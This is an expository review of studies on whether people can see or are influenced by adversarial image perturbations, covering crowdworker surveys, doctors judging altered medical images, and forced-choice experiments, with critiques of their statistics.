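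| ε | NES | Bandits | Square | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 14 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The researchers also tested NES at other strengths, and its score reached 0.82 at ε = 50, the strength used in the example. They do not clearly state the norm or the pixel scale of ε, so readers cannot assume that ε = 12 here means 12/255 under L∞.

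A majority label is a poor guide to what individual workers saw. Suppose that six of the eleven workers correctly call every altered face altered, and the other five call it unaltered. The majority is right every time, as it would be if the panel were unanimous, although the average worker detects only 55% of the altered faces. If one of the six called them all unaltered instead, the majority's score would drop from 100% to zero. Similarly, a worker who spots every altered face has no effect on the result if the other ten miss them all.

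With two possible answers and independent errors, the share of correct majority labels for workers who are each right with probability p is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers from eleven. If each worker is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 75% of the time. Individual accuracies of 70% and 80% give votes that are right 92% and 99% of the time. The score of 0.99 for Square at ε = 18 could therefore come from workers who each misjudged about one face in five. Voting helps less when workers make the same errors, and real errors are not fully independent because an odd-looking photograph can mislead the whole panel.

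The vote also exaggerates the effect of the criterion. If a set has equal numbers of altered and clean faces, and workers are right about 65% of each, the majority label is correct 85% of the time. More cautious workers, who detect 40% of the altered faces and correctly pass 90% of the clean ones, also have an individual accuracy of 65%. But their majority label is correct for only 25% of the altered faces and nearly all the clean ones, or 62% overall, which is slightly worse than a single worker. The example at ε = 50 may have encouraged this kind of caution, because most of the attacked faces in the test were far less distorted.

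Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing and describe the results for NES and Bandits at ε = 12 as indistinguishable from it. That baseline assumes equal numbers of altered and unaltered faces, but they do not report the proportions. They also do not explain how they scored a face when "could not tell" won the vote or when no answer had a majority. They report accuracy for altered and unaltered faces together, so readers cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity from the results.

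The scores are also imprecise. With 100 faces, the 95% margin of error around 0.5 is about ten percentage points, even before accounting for the same eleven workers judging ten faces at a time. Most of the scores for NES, Bandits and SimBA fall within that margin. This matters for the paper's main finding, that no attack succeeded every time while escaping human detection. Bandits at ε = 20 fooled the recognition system in 99.8% of cases, and its score of 0.54 with human judges does not show that people could detect it.

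Square's changes were clearly visible from ε = 16 upward. Square always changes the image by the full amount ε allows, while the other attacks often stop once they succeed. At ε = 16, its average L2 distance was 11.6 in the paper's units, more than twice that of NES. The attacks in the four columns therefore changed the images by different amounts at the same ε.

The quality of the answers is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues had also planned to use Mechanical Turk, but gave up after 200 questionnaires because workers called about half of the identical pairs and about half of the completely different pairs different. The Mechanical Turk workers tested by Guo and colleagues passed a similar check. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues report no comparable check. Random answers would pull their scores towards chance and make faint perturbations seem less visible than they were.

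### When people see artifacts in original faces

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings under better-controlled conditions for *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*. The paper studies alterations that protect a portrait from face-swapping software, which pastes one person's face onto another's picture. The researchers tested 72 people in one room on the same 27-inch monitor. Participants first practised on two good originals and two images with obvious noise. Each then rated 25 original faces and 25 faces altered by each of three attacks, seeing each picture for two seconds. The conference paper and its full appendix appeared online in June 2026.

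Participants gave 7.4% of the original faces a rating of 4 or 5. It is tempting to read this as a false-alarm rate of 7.4%, but the scale does not support that:

- 1: certain that there is no artifact
- 2: slight artifacts in a few regions
- 3: artifacts on the face that do not affect image quality
- 4: strong artifacts on the face that affect image quality
- 5: strong artifacts everywhere that seriously affect image quality

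Participants who chose 2 or 3 also reported an artifact, so 7.4% is the false-alarm rate only for strong artifacts. The rate for artifacts of any kind is the share of originals rated 2 to 5, which the paper does not report. It must be at least 7.4% and may be much higher.

Even a rating of 5 for an original photograph is not necessarily a mistake, because participants were judging artifacts and were not asked whether the image had been tampered with. An original may contain blur or traces of compression, and a participant who reports them is right about the artifact. The scale also mixes certainty, severity and location, and it has no rating for a participant who thinks an image is probably clean.

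The three attacks can still be compared with the originals at a cut-off of 4. Participants gave a 4 or 5 to 74.1% of the faces altered by Disrupt Attack (2020), 61.1% of those altered by CMUA (2022) and 34.5% of those altered by the researchers' own method, AIR. Subtracting the 7.4% for originals gives J values of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.27. A full count of the ratings would give the sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off, which would show whether the order of the attacks depends on how strict the observer is.

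Disrupt Attack and CMUA had an L∞ bound of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or nearly 13 grey levels. AIR adds noise of at most 0.02, about 5 grey levels, but also uses a neural network to change the lighting on the face. The 34.5% rate for AIR is therefore not evidence of how visible a small perturbation is. That rate is also nearly five times the rate for originals, which is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' claim that AIR avoids noticeable noise.

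### Where detection begins

If the detection threshold is defined as the perturbation size at which 50% of answers are "perturbed", it lies between 2/255 and 4/255 in the bird survey. Participants may have begun to do better than guessing at a smaller size, but this can't be determined without the false-alarm rate, which is missing.

The other studies do not narrow this range. Liu and colleagues used 8/255 for most of their noise attacks and did not test a series of strengths. Lyu and colleagues tested each attack at one strength. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues varied ε, and their scores for the Square attack became unmistakable between 14 and 16, but those numbers have no clear equivalent in grey levels. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate single images, but the attacks they studied have no pixel-norm bound, so there is no ε to compare.

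Detection rates differ widely even at 8/255. Participants in the bird survey called more than 80% of the perturbed birds perturbed, while the students with clean references flagged 49.4% of the images with noise. The bird survey used larger photographs and showed examples of the perturbation itself. The students saw only clean examples, and their average includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes much smaller changes than a bound of 8/255 allows. However, enlarging the small images should have made the students' task easier. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so the gap of 30 percentage points can't be attributed to any one of them.

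Scores are not always higher when observers can see the original. At 8/255, the volunteers tested by Xu and colleagues picked out the perturbed portrait in only 61% of pairs, although the original was beside it. This does not show that the original made detection harder, because the tasks and images differed, and participants in the bird survey could score hits just by tending to call images altered. Establishing a common threshold would require testing the same pictures with the same attack, display size and examples, and publishing the false-alarm rate.

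## Tests with radiologists and pathologists

Radiologists and pathologists might spot perturbations that lay observers miss, because they know how healthy tissue and ordinary scanner noise look. They might also overlook some, because they have learned to ignore blemishes that don't affect the diagnosis. There is little evidence for either view. In two studies of medical images, a total of three observers tried to detect adversarial noise. Five radiologists took part in a larger test, but they were looking for lesions that a neural network had inserted or removed.

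### One doctor and three kidney-tumour tiles

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, measured how strong a perturbation has to be before a doctor sees it. They trained two kinds of classifier to identify the subtype of kidney tumours from scans of stained slides, cut into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. One was ResNet, a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other was a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and weighs the relations between them.

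The researchers picked three tiles at random and attacked each with PGD at 50 strengths from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5. A medical doctor who did not know the strengths sorted the tiles into "noise detectable" and "no noise detectable". The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the answers to estimate the detection threshold, which was ε = 0.19 for noise computed against ResNet and ε = 0.13 for noise computed against the vision transformer.

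The classifiers failed at much smaller strengths. The researchers scored them by the area under the receiver operating curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a case of a given subtype above a case of another. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They also attacked a ResNet that distinguished two types of stomach cancer:

| ε | Grey levels, if the scale is 0 to 1 | ResNet, kidney | ViT, kidney | ResNet, stomach |
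|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

At an attack strength of 0.0015, ResNet did worse than guessing on kidney tumours and ranked the stomach cancers exactly the wrong way round. The doctor's threshold for detecting noise computed against ResNet was 127 times as high. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed at strengths far below what humans can perceive.

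The article does not state the pixel scale of ε. It cannot be 0 to 255, because the larger threshold would then be about a fifth of a grey level, which nobody could see. On the 0 to 1 scale, the two thresholds are about 48 and 33 grey levels, and the strengths in the table are all less than half a level. Saving a tile altered at those strengths in an 8-bit file would round the changes away and restore the clean image, so neither a doctor nor a classifier could detect them. An attack at those strengths works only if the attacker can alter the pixel values after the software has loaded the image.

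This weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. The smallest change that a saved image can preserve is one grey level, or ε ≈ 0.0039. That should harm the classifier at least as much as 0.0015 does, and it is still 33 times smaller than the lower of the two thresholds. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that perturbations of about this size (ε = 0.004) cut the accuracy of other medical classifiers to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. These accuracy figures are not evidence of what clinicians can see, although the review infers from them that the classifiers rely on patterns clinicians cannot perceive.

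The doctor's thresholds may be lower than they appear. Software often converts pixel values before passing them to a network, and the usual conversion for ResNet divides values on the 0 to 1 scale by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. If Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues set ε after that conversion, the thresholds were about 11 and 7 grey levels.

On either reading, they are higher than the 2 to 4 levels at which half the answers in the bird survey were "perturbed". Stained tissue is full of fine detail that can mask noise, and the doctor may have wanted strong evidence before reporting any. If PGD took few or small steps, it may also have fallen short of its bound, leaving less noise in the tiles than ε suggests.

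The threshold also depends on how often the doctor reported noise in clean tiles, but each series had too few clean tiles to measure this well. It had three, one for each picture at ε = 0, and 147 attacked ones. A doctor who reported noise in a fifth of all clean tiles would still make no false alarms on three of them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Each picture also appeared 50 times, so the doctor could compare versions from memory, as could the participants in the bird survey.

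A figure caption in the article gives 0.19 as the average threshold for human perception, but this is at most an average over three tiles. Because only one doctor was tested, the results cannot show how much doctors differ or be used to calculate kappa, which requires two observers. Testing more tiles would not have changed this. Showing each tile twice would have measured the doctor's consistency, but not agreement with other doctors. The article also does not say that the doctor was a pathologist. A pathologist did take part in *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), but only to relabel original and attacked tiles by their tumour content.

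The gap between 0.19 and 0.13 is hard to interpret for the same reasons. The noise computed against the vision transformer followed the borders of the patches into which the transformer divides an image, while the noise for ResNet had no such order. A regular grid may well be easier to see. But both curves come from one doctor, so the difference could also come from practice if the doctor judged the transformer series last.

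Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues play down attacks at ε = 0.1 because that strength is "at the threshold for human perception". But it is below both of the thresholds they measured, so the doctor would have missed most tiles attacked at that strength. At ε = 0.0015, the vision transformer was much more robust than ResNet: PGD changed its answers on 14% of tiles, compared with 50% for ResNet. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 61% and 64%, so the transformer had lost nearly all of its advantage.

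### Two observers and fifty skin lesions

In *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems* (2020), Allyn, Allou and colleagues pointed out that an earlier study of attacks on medical classifiers had called its changes imperceptible without showing them to anyone. They attacked a classifier that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. They trained a second neural network to perturb each photograph so that the classifier would label the lesion a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole. The classifier then labeled every lesion a mole, including every melanoma. Its accuracy was still 67%, down from 84%, because about two thirds of the photographs did show moles.

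Two observers, working separately, then judged 50 randomly chosen images. Together they had a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 42.5%. Allyn and colleagues do not state how many of the 50 were perturbed, but the widths of their confidence intervals are consistent with 30 perturbed and 20 clean images, each judged twice. If so, the observers answered "perturbed" in 35 of 60 judgments of perturbed images (58.3%) and 23 of 40 judgments of clean ones (57.5%). J is 0.008, close to zero.

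This result is better evidence than the doctor's threshold in one respect, because it includes a usable false-alarm rate. The observers were suspicious of more than half of all the images, attacked or not, so a sensitivity above 50% does not by itself show that they could detect attacks.

The sample is too small to support the article's claim that humans cannot detect such attacks. The 95% interval for J runs from about −0.19 to 0.21, and the true interval is probably somewhat wider because both observers judged the same images. These two observers probably could not detect noise as well as the students who judged single images without references, whose J was at least 0.30, but they may have had some weak ability to detect it. The article also does not report the perturbation's size under any norm or the observers' profession, so the result cannot be used as a threshold or as evidence about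 dermatologists.

Allyn and colleagues are unusual in reporting observer agreement for adversarial noise on medical images. Their kappa was −0.22, so the two observers agreed less often than expected by chance. The printed 95% interval, −0.49 to −0.04, is entirely below zero. But the second minus sign may be a misprint, because an interval symmetric around −0.22 that starts at −0.49 would end near +0.05.

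Tests with wholly synthetic medical images have given positive kappas. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.173 between two dermatologists who sorted real from generated skin images, and *PanoDiff-SR* (2025) reports kappas of 0.42 to 0.62 between pairs of observers who did the same with dental X-rays. A generator that creates a whole image can leave odd anatomy or texture that several observers notice, so these values don't indicate how much agreement to expect on faint noise.

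### An attack that no observer judged

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, made a much stronger claim about invisibility without an observer test to support it. Foundation models are large networks trained on many slides, and they produce descriptions of tissue samples for other software to use. The researchers computed one fixed pattern that disrupts these descriptions when added to any image. With the model used to compute the pattern, the accuracy of tissue classification fell from 97.4% to 12.3%. The pattern also impaired six other foundation models that were not used to design it, whereas random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect.

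The attack could change each pixel value by at most 20 on the 0 to 255 scale (L∞, ε = 20). Wang and colleagues call the changes visually imperceptible and support this with side-by-side pictures of original and attacked tissue. The journal version, published in June 2026, describes no test in which pathologists or anyone else judged the images, and it reports no sensitivity, specificity or kappa for the claim.

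There are good reasons to doubt that the perturbation is invisible. Its bound of 20 levels is two and a half times the 8/255 at which participants in the bird survey called more than 80% of pictures perturbed. Many of the pattern's values are at the 20-level bound. Dense tissue detail may hide the pattern, but one of the classes tested was fat, which is mostly empty background. The researchers reported "clear visual perturbations" when they applied the pattern to a second collection of tumour images.

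The pattern also contains a grid that matches the patches of the vision transformers, and dark spots that resemble cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues attribute the spots to pathology models' attention to nuclei. Pathologists look at nuclei too, so they could fail to recognise a spot as noise and still let it affect how they read the tissue. The fixed design might also reveal the attack. Each tile covers about 112 micrometres of tissue, and an attacker who altered every tile of a stored slide would repeat the same marks at that interval across the specimen. A pathologist who had seen the pattern once would know what to look for on every later slide, which is not true of noise computed separately for each image.

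Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested a doctor, but because the pixel scale is missing, it is unclear whether that doctor could detect a perturbation bounded at 20 grey levels. The bound is below both of the doctor's thresholds if they were 33 and 48 grey levels, but well above both if they were 7 and 11.

Wang and colleagues measured how well a small detection network could detect their perturbation. It flagged 99.66% of attacked images and passed 98.69% of clean ones, which gives a J of 0.98. They could have shown the same mixture of images to a few pathologists and scored their answers the same way.

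Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues still propose a human check as the last line of defence, since a pathologist who reads the slide independently would notice that the software's diagnosis does not fit the tissue. This check detects the attack by its effect on the software's output, so it works even if the noise is invisible. It fails where nobody can check the output by eye. They give the example of software that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment, where an error may be discovered only much later.

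### Five radiologists and altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, considered noise attacks relatively easy to catch for that same reason and tried to make attacks that were harder to detect. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks. One generator inserted signs of cancer into normal mammograms, and another removed them from mammograms of patients with cancer. The results show how much experts can differ when they look for tampering and how a short training affects their performance. They are not evidence about the visibility of faint noise, because the generators changed what the images show, with no bound ε.

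The altered images fooled a cancer-detection classifier in 251 of the 363 cases that it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists, four of them attending physicians and one a fellow still in training, then looked for alterations in five sessions:

1. They viewed 100 mammograms that they knew to be real.
2. They judged another 100, all of them real, without knowing it.
3. They judged 436 mammograms, of which 215 were real and 221 altered.
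4. They studied 100 examples that showed a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side.
5. They judged 440 new mammograms, of which 223 were real and 217 altered.

Readers saw one image at a time in the judging sessions and answered "real", "not real" or "unsure". An "unsure" counted as an error for either kind of image, but no reader gave that answer to more than 6% of the images. The table compares their results before and after the training in session 4:

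| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Sensitivity before | Specificity before | J before | Sensitivity after | Specificity after | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 (13) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 3 (12) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 4 (7) | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 5 (under 1) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.65 | −0.08 |

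Zhou and colleagues summarise the results before training as a detection rate of 29% to 71%, which is the range of sensitivities and doesn't account for false alarms. Reader 5 had a higher sensitivity (44%) than Readers 1 and 3, but she also rejected 39% of the real mammograms, so her answers were almost no help in telling which images were altered. Reader 3 caught fewer alterations but made almost no false alarms. Her d′ before training was about the same as Reader 4's, although her J was much lower.

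The spread between readers is the most useful result for judging tests with a single observer. If Zhou and colleagues had recruited only Reader 4, they would have reported that radiologists catch seven in ten altered mammograms with few false alarms, whereas Reader 5 alone would have led them to report that radiologists cannot detect the alterations at all. Nobody can tell where the doctor in the kidney-tumour test would fall in that range. Zhou and colleagues do not report kappa, though the readers' totals allow a rough estimate.

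### What the training changed

The five readers' average J went from 0.29 before the training to 0.27 after it, so the group did not improve. Reader 3 clearly improved, from 0.35 to 0.48, and Reader 4 stayed at 0.65. Reader 5 fell from 0.05 to −0.08, which means that after the training she rejected real mammograms more often than altered ones. With about 220 images of each kind, the margin of error on each of her J values is roughly 0.09, so both are consistent with guessing.

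After the training, Reader 2's sensitivity rose from 51% to 65%, but her specificity fell by even more. She flagged 72% of the mammograms with an inserted lesion, but also 69% of those with a genuine cancer, up from 36% before. The training seems to have taught her to treat a suspicious lesion as a sign of tampering. Reader 1 changed in the same direction, accepting 94% of the genuine cancers as real before the training and 72% after it. These percentages are rough because there were only 36 genuine cancers in the earlier session and 39 in the later one, but the change for Reader 2 is large.

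Zhou and colleagues argue that a few more false alarms would be tolerable in a clinic, since they lead only to extra checks. This argument is less reassuring if the false alarms occur mainly in patients who have cancer.

The training format may be partly to blame. The examples let readers compare each altered mammogram with its original and see the exact difference, while the test showed single images. Knowing where a network tends to change an image does not tell a reader what the change looks like without the original for comparison. The readers also had no instructor and no feedback on their own answers. No control group judged both sets without the training in between, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the changes in the readers' performance.

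Exposure to altered images without any teaching seems to have helped Reader 4 more. She accepted only 60% of mammograms as real in session 2, where all were real, but 94% of the real ones in session 3, where half the mammograms were altered. Rates also rose for Reader 1 (89% to 94%), Reader 2 (60% to 65%), Reader 3 (92% to nearly 100%) and Reader 5 (53% to 61%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing altered images helped the readers recognise real ones, even though nobody told them which were which. A radiologist who has heard that tampering is possible but has never seen an example might therefore mistake real images for altered ones as often as the readers did in session 2.

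Readers 1 and 2 also judged images made at a lower resolution, 1024 × 832 pixels instead of 1728 × 1408. Reader 1 did much better on these than on the high-resolution images, with a J of 0.54 before the training and 0.52 after it. Reader 2 had a J of 0.23 before and 0.18 after. The training again made little difference, and the quality of the forgery affected Reader 1's results far more. Zhou and colleagues consider the high-resolution forgeries more plausible and so harder to tell from real mammograms.

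### Whether experience helps

Years of practice did not predict success. Before the training, the rank correlation between experience and J was 0.1, and the reader with the highest J had the second-shortest career. Five readers are too few to rule out an effect, but the data do not support Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that inspecting images for tampering requires more clinical experience. They based it on Readers 4 and 5, whom they grouped together as less experienced because neither gained from the training. However, Reader 4 was already detecting most of the alterations before the training, while Reader 5 showed no ability to detect them before or after it.

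Spending more time did not help either. Reader 4, the fastest of the five, spent 51 minutes on the 436 images in session 3, or about seven seconds per image. Reader 5 spent 136 minutes.

Because these comparisons are all between radiologists, they cannot show what a medical education adds. Someone who knows how tumours grow and how breast tissue overlaps on an X-ray can be expected to have a large advantage in detecting inserted lesions. There is less reason to expect this for faint noise, which contains no anatomical errors to notice. An expert's advantage there would have to come from familiarity with the normal grain of the image, and neither Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues nor Allyn and colleagues compared experts with non-experts.

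### Noticing without a warning

All of these observers knew that they were looking for something. A radiologist at work is looking for disease and may not think to question an image, even one they could recognise as altered. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study published in March 2026 that tested this. Seventeen radiologists who did not know the study's purpose rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, some of which ChatGPT had generated. When then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified generated images. After the radiologists learned that the set contained synthetic images, they distinguished real from synthetic with a mean accuracy of 75%.

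The 41% appears to be the share of radiologists who noticed something before being told, seven out of 17, while the 75% is the share of correct answers after they were told, in a task where guessing gives about 50%. No radiologist scored above 92% once told, so even if all seven who had noticed something reached that score, the other ten must have averaged at least 63% for the mean to be 75%. As a group, the radiologists who had noticed nothing could therefore do better than guessing once they knew there was something to look for.

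ChatGPT generated these X-rays from scratch, so neither percentage applies to small perturbations. The effect of the warning probably does apply, because it depends on what radiologists are looking for, not on how the image was made. The detection rates for the kidney-tumour tiles, skin lesions and mammograms all come from people who had been told to look for altered images, so a clinic should expect lower rates from staff who haven't been told.

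## Tests that ask what the image shows

A visibly altered image can still be easy to name, so correct answers about what an image shows do not establish that people cannot see the perturbation. Some researchers draw that conclusion from correct answers without asking observers whether the image looks altered.

A perturbation can also affect people without changing what they report. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat so that classifiers label it a dog. The ears, whiskers and outline are still much stronger evidence of a cat than any hint of a dog in the perturbation, so a person says "cat" whether or not the hint had some effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, call the two kinds of evidence the predominant and the subordinate signal. To measure the influence of the subordinate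 signal, experimenters have to reduce the predominant one by showing the picture very briefly, or cancel it by asking people to choose between two versions of the same picture.

### Digits and tumour tiles

In a 2015 experiment, 349 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether images of handwritten digits showed a digit and, if so, which one. The attack turned selected pixels fully white, on average about 32 of the 784 in each image. Workers named 95% of the unaltered digits correctly. They still named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 112 pixels, but only 71% when it had changed more. The researchers concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbation, although turning a black pixel white changes it as much as possible and nobody asked the workers whether they saw stray white dots.

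Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, ran a similar test with one pathologist. They chose 20 tiles of breast tissue that each contained at least five tumour cells and that a neural network had classified correctly before a PGD attack and wrongly after it. The pathologist, who did not know the original labels, judged two sets of the same tiles. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the 20 originals and 18 of the 20 attacked tiles in the first set, and in 18 of each in the second.

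The attack therefore changed the network's answer on every tile without any apparent effect on the pathologist's. Foote and colleagues describe such perturbations as imperceptible to trained pathologists, but they asked only about tumour cells, so a pathologist who noticed noise in every attacked tile could have given the same answers. Each tile counts for five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small influence on the diagnosis. Because every tile contained tumour, the test also cannot show whether an attack might lead a pathologist to see tumour in healthy tissue.

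### A glimpse of a cat or a dog

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues limited viewing time to weaken the predominant signal and test whether perturbations influenced people's answers. Their 38 observers saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean pictures, and a perturbation could cause more.

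The researchers let the noise change each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels (an L∞ bound of 32/255), four times the usual 8/255, and deliberately made it large enough to notice. They computed it against ten networks at once, because noise that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred each network's input towards the edges, because human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze.

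For comparison, the researchers showed observers the same pictures with an upside-down version of the perturbation added. This flipped noise has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Observers made more errors with the aligned noise than with the flipped noise. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported the experiment again in 2023, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

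Aligned noise might cause errors just by hiding useful details, such as the edge of an ear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both answers were wrong. An observer might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a bound of 40 grey levels, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer one animal, yet observers chose the intended answer more than half the time. This bias appeared mainly in quick responses and was not statistically significant in the slowest third.

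When 50 online participants later sorted cats from dogs with no time limit, they erred on 13.5% of pictures with aligned noise and 8.9% with flipped noise. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the difference could be partly due to the noise hiding details.

### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, with L∞ bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, side by side. They could look for as long as they liked before answering a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions came from the same photograph, its content could not favour either answer.

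Three experiments, each with about 390 online participants, paired the pictures differently:

| The two versions | Choices of the predicted image above 50% (95% interval) | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like and less cat-like to networks | 3 to 5 points | People may prefer the sharper picture |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | The aligned noise looks more distorted |
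| Another object perturbed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question makes little sense |

The third pairing is the most convincing because participants judged the same pair under both questions, in alternating blocks, and their choices changed with the question. A difference in sharpness or damage alone would not explain why people picked one picture as more cat-like and the other as more truck-like. For the second pairing, a control experiment confirmed that the aligned noise looked more distorted but indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

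The bias grew with ε and was above chance even at 2 grey levels. At that strength, participants in the third experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When people named single perturbed images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels, so a naming test would have missed most of the influence measured by the paired choices.

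In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, an account of the work for Google DeepMind, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Elsayed and Mozer attribute the bias to signals too weak to produce confidence or awareness.

### Why 52% can be reliable

Each participant made 104 choices, eight of which were attention checks with an obvious answer. If the four strengths appeared equally often, that leaves 24 choices at each. A person who guesses 24 times will choose the predicted image half the time on average, but with a standard deviation of

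√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points. A true rate of 52% is impossible to recognise in one person's answers. With 389 people there are 9,336 choices, and the standard deviation of the overall rate shrinks to about half a percentage point. A bias of two points is then nearly four standard deviations from guessing. The researchers' own test, which compares the participants' individual rates with 50%, gives a similar figure (t = 3.45).

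Evidence that weak is even harder to find with yes/no answers. In the simplest signal detection model, 52% correct in a choice between two images corresponds to

d′ = √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07

The factor √2 arises because the observer can compare two images. In a yes/no task, someone with this d′ and a false-alarm rate of 10% would answer "yes" to 11.3% of the images that contain the signal. Researchers would need more than 8,000 yes/no answers to have an even chance of distinguishing 11.3% from 10% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only about 2,400 forced choices to have the same chance of distinguishing 52% from 50%. The evidence in most images falls short of a cautious observer's criterion for "yes", whereas even a slight preference can decide a forced choice.

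The instructions matter for the same reason. In a test of influence, people who felt they were guessing would press a "cannot tell" button like the one in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, which would remove much of the evidence.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations can bias people's answers by much more than a few points. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compares perturbations from ordinary networks with perturbations from networks trained to resist attacks. Those from ordinary networks had very little effect on how people categorised pictures. With those from the attack-resistant networks, at an L2 bound of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

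That bound is fairly large. On the 0 to 1 scale, it would allow a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels per value in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Perturbations like these can add recognisable features, so a person may both notice the change and be influenced by it. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same approach to make pictures clearer examples of their own category and help people learn to classify them. One of its enhanced photographs gained what looks like an extra antelope in the foreground.

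### A brain-imaging study with no change in behaviour

In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), fourteen participants in a brain scanner saw pictures for 300 milliseconds each and pressed a button when two in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Their average accuracy did not differ significantly between clean pictures (97.5%), pictures attacked with PGD (97.7%), pictures attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method (96.6%) and pictures with random noise (99.2%).

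Their brain activity did vary with the type of noise. Activity patterns for the two attacks slightly but significantly resembled the patterns inside a neural network processing the clean pictures, while those for random noise did not. Han and colleagues suggest that the early visual cortex registers adversarial noise and that a later stage corrects for it.

The behavioural result is weak evidence that the perturbations had no influence on people, because the task was so easy that scores were close to 100% in every condition. With 14 participants, the test could also have missed a difference of two percentage points. The choice of target made an effect even harder to find. Both attacks were meant to make the network classify the picture as a gibbon, but half the pictures were faces of people or animals, and a participant who saw a gibbon in place of a face would still have correctly answered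 "animate".

The size of the noise is also misleading. The researchers set ε = 48, but their PGD attack started from random noise of up to 48 levels and then took at most 20 steps of one level each. Much of the noise participants saw was therefore random and not directed at any category.

### When the answer options create the agreement

Forced choice can also exaggerate how far people and networks agree. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used a series of forced-choice tests to argue that people can anticipate how machines will classify adversarial images. Their results show how much the options offered can affect people's answers. Most of the tests used "fooling" images, synthetic patterns or static that networks confidently label as objects, so the results don't measure how visible small perturbations are.

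Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (*eLife*, 2020). In one test, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But participants counted as agreeing if they matched the network on just two of the 48 images, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. By this method, 45% of participants would count as agreeing if everyone guessed at random. The average participant matched the network on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected from guessing.

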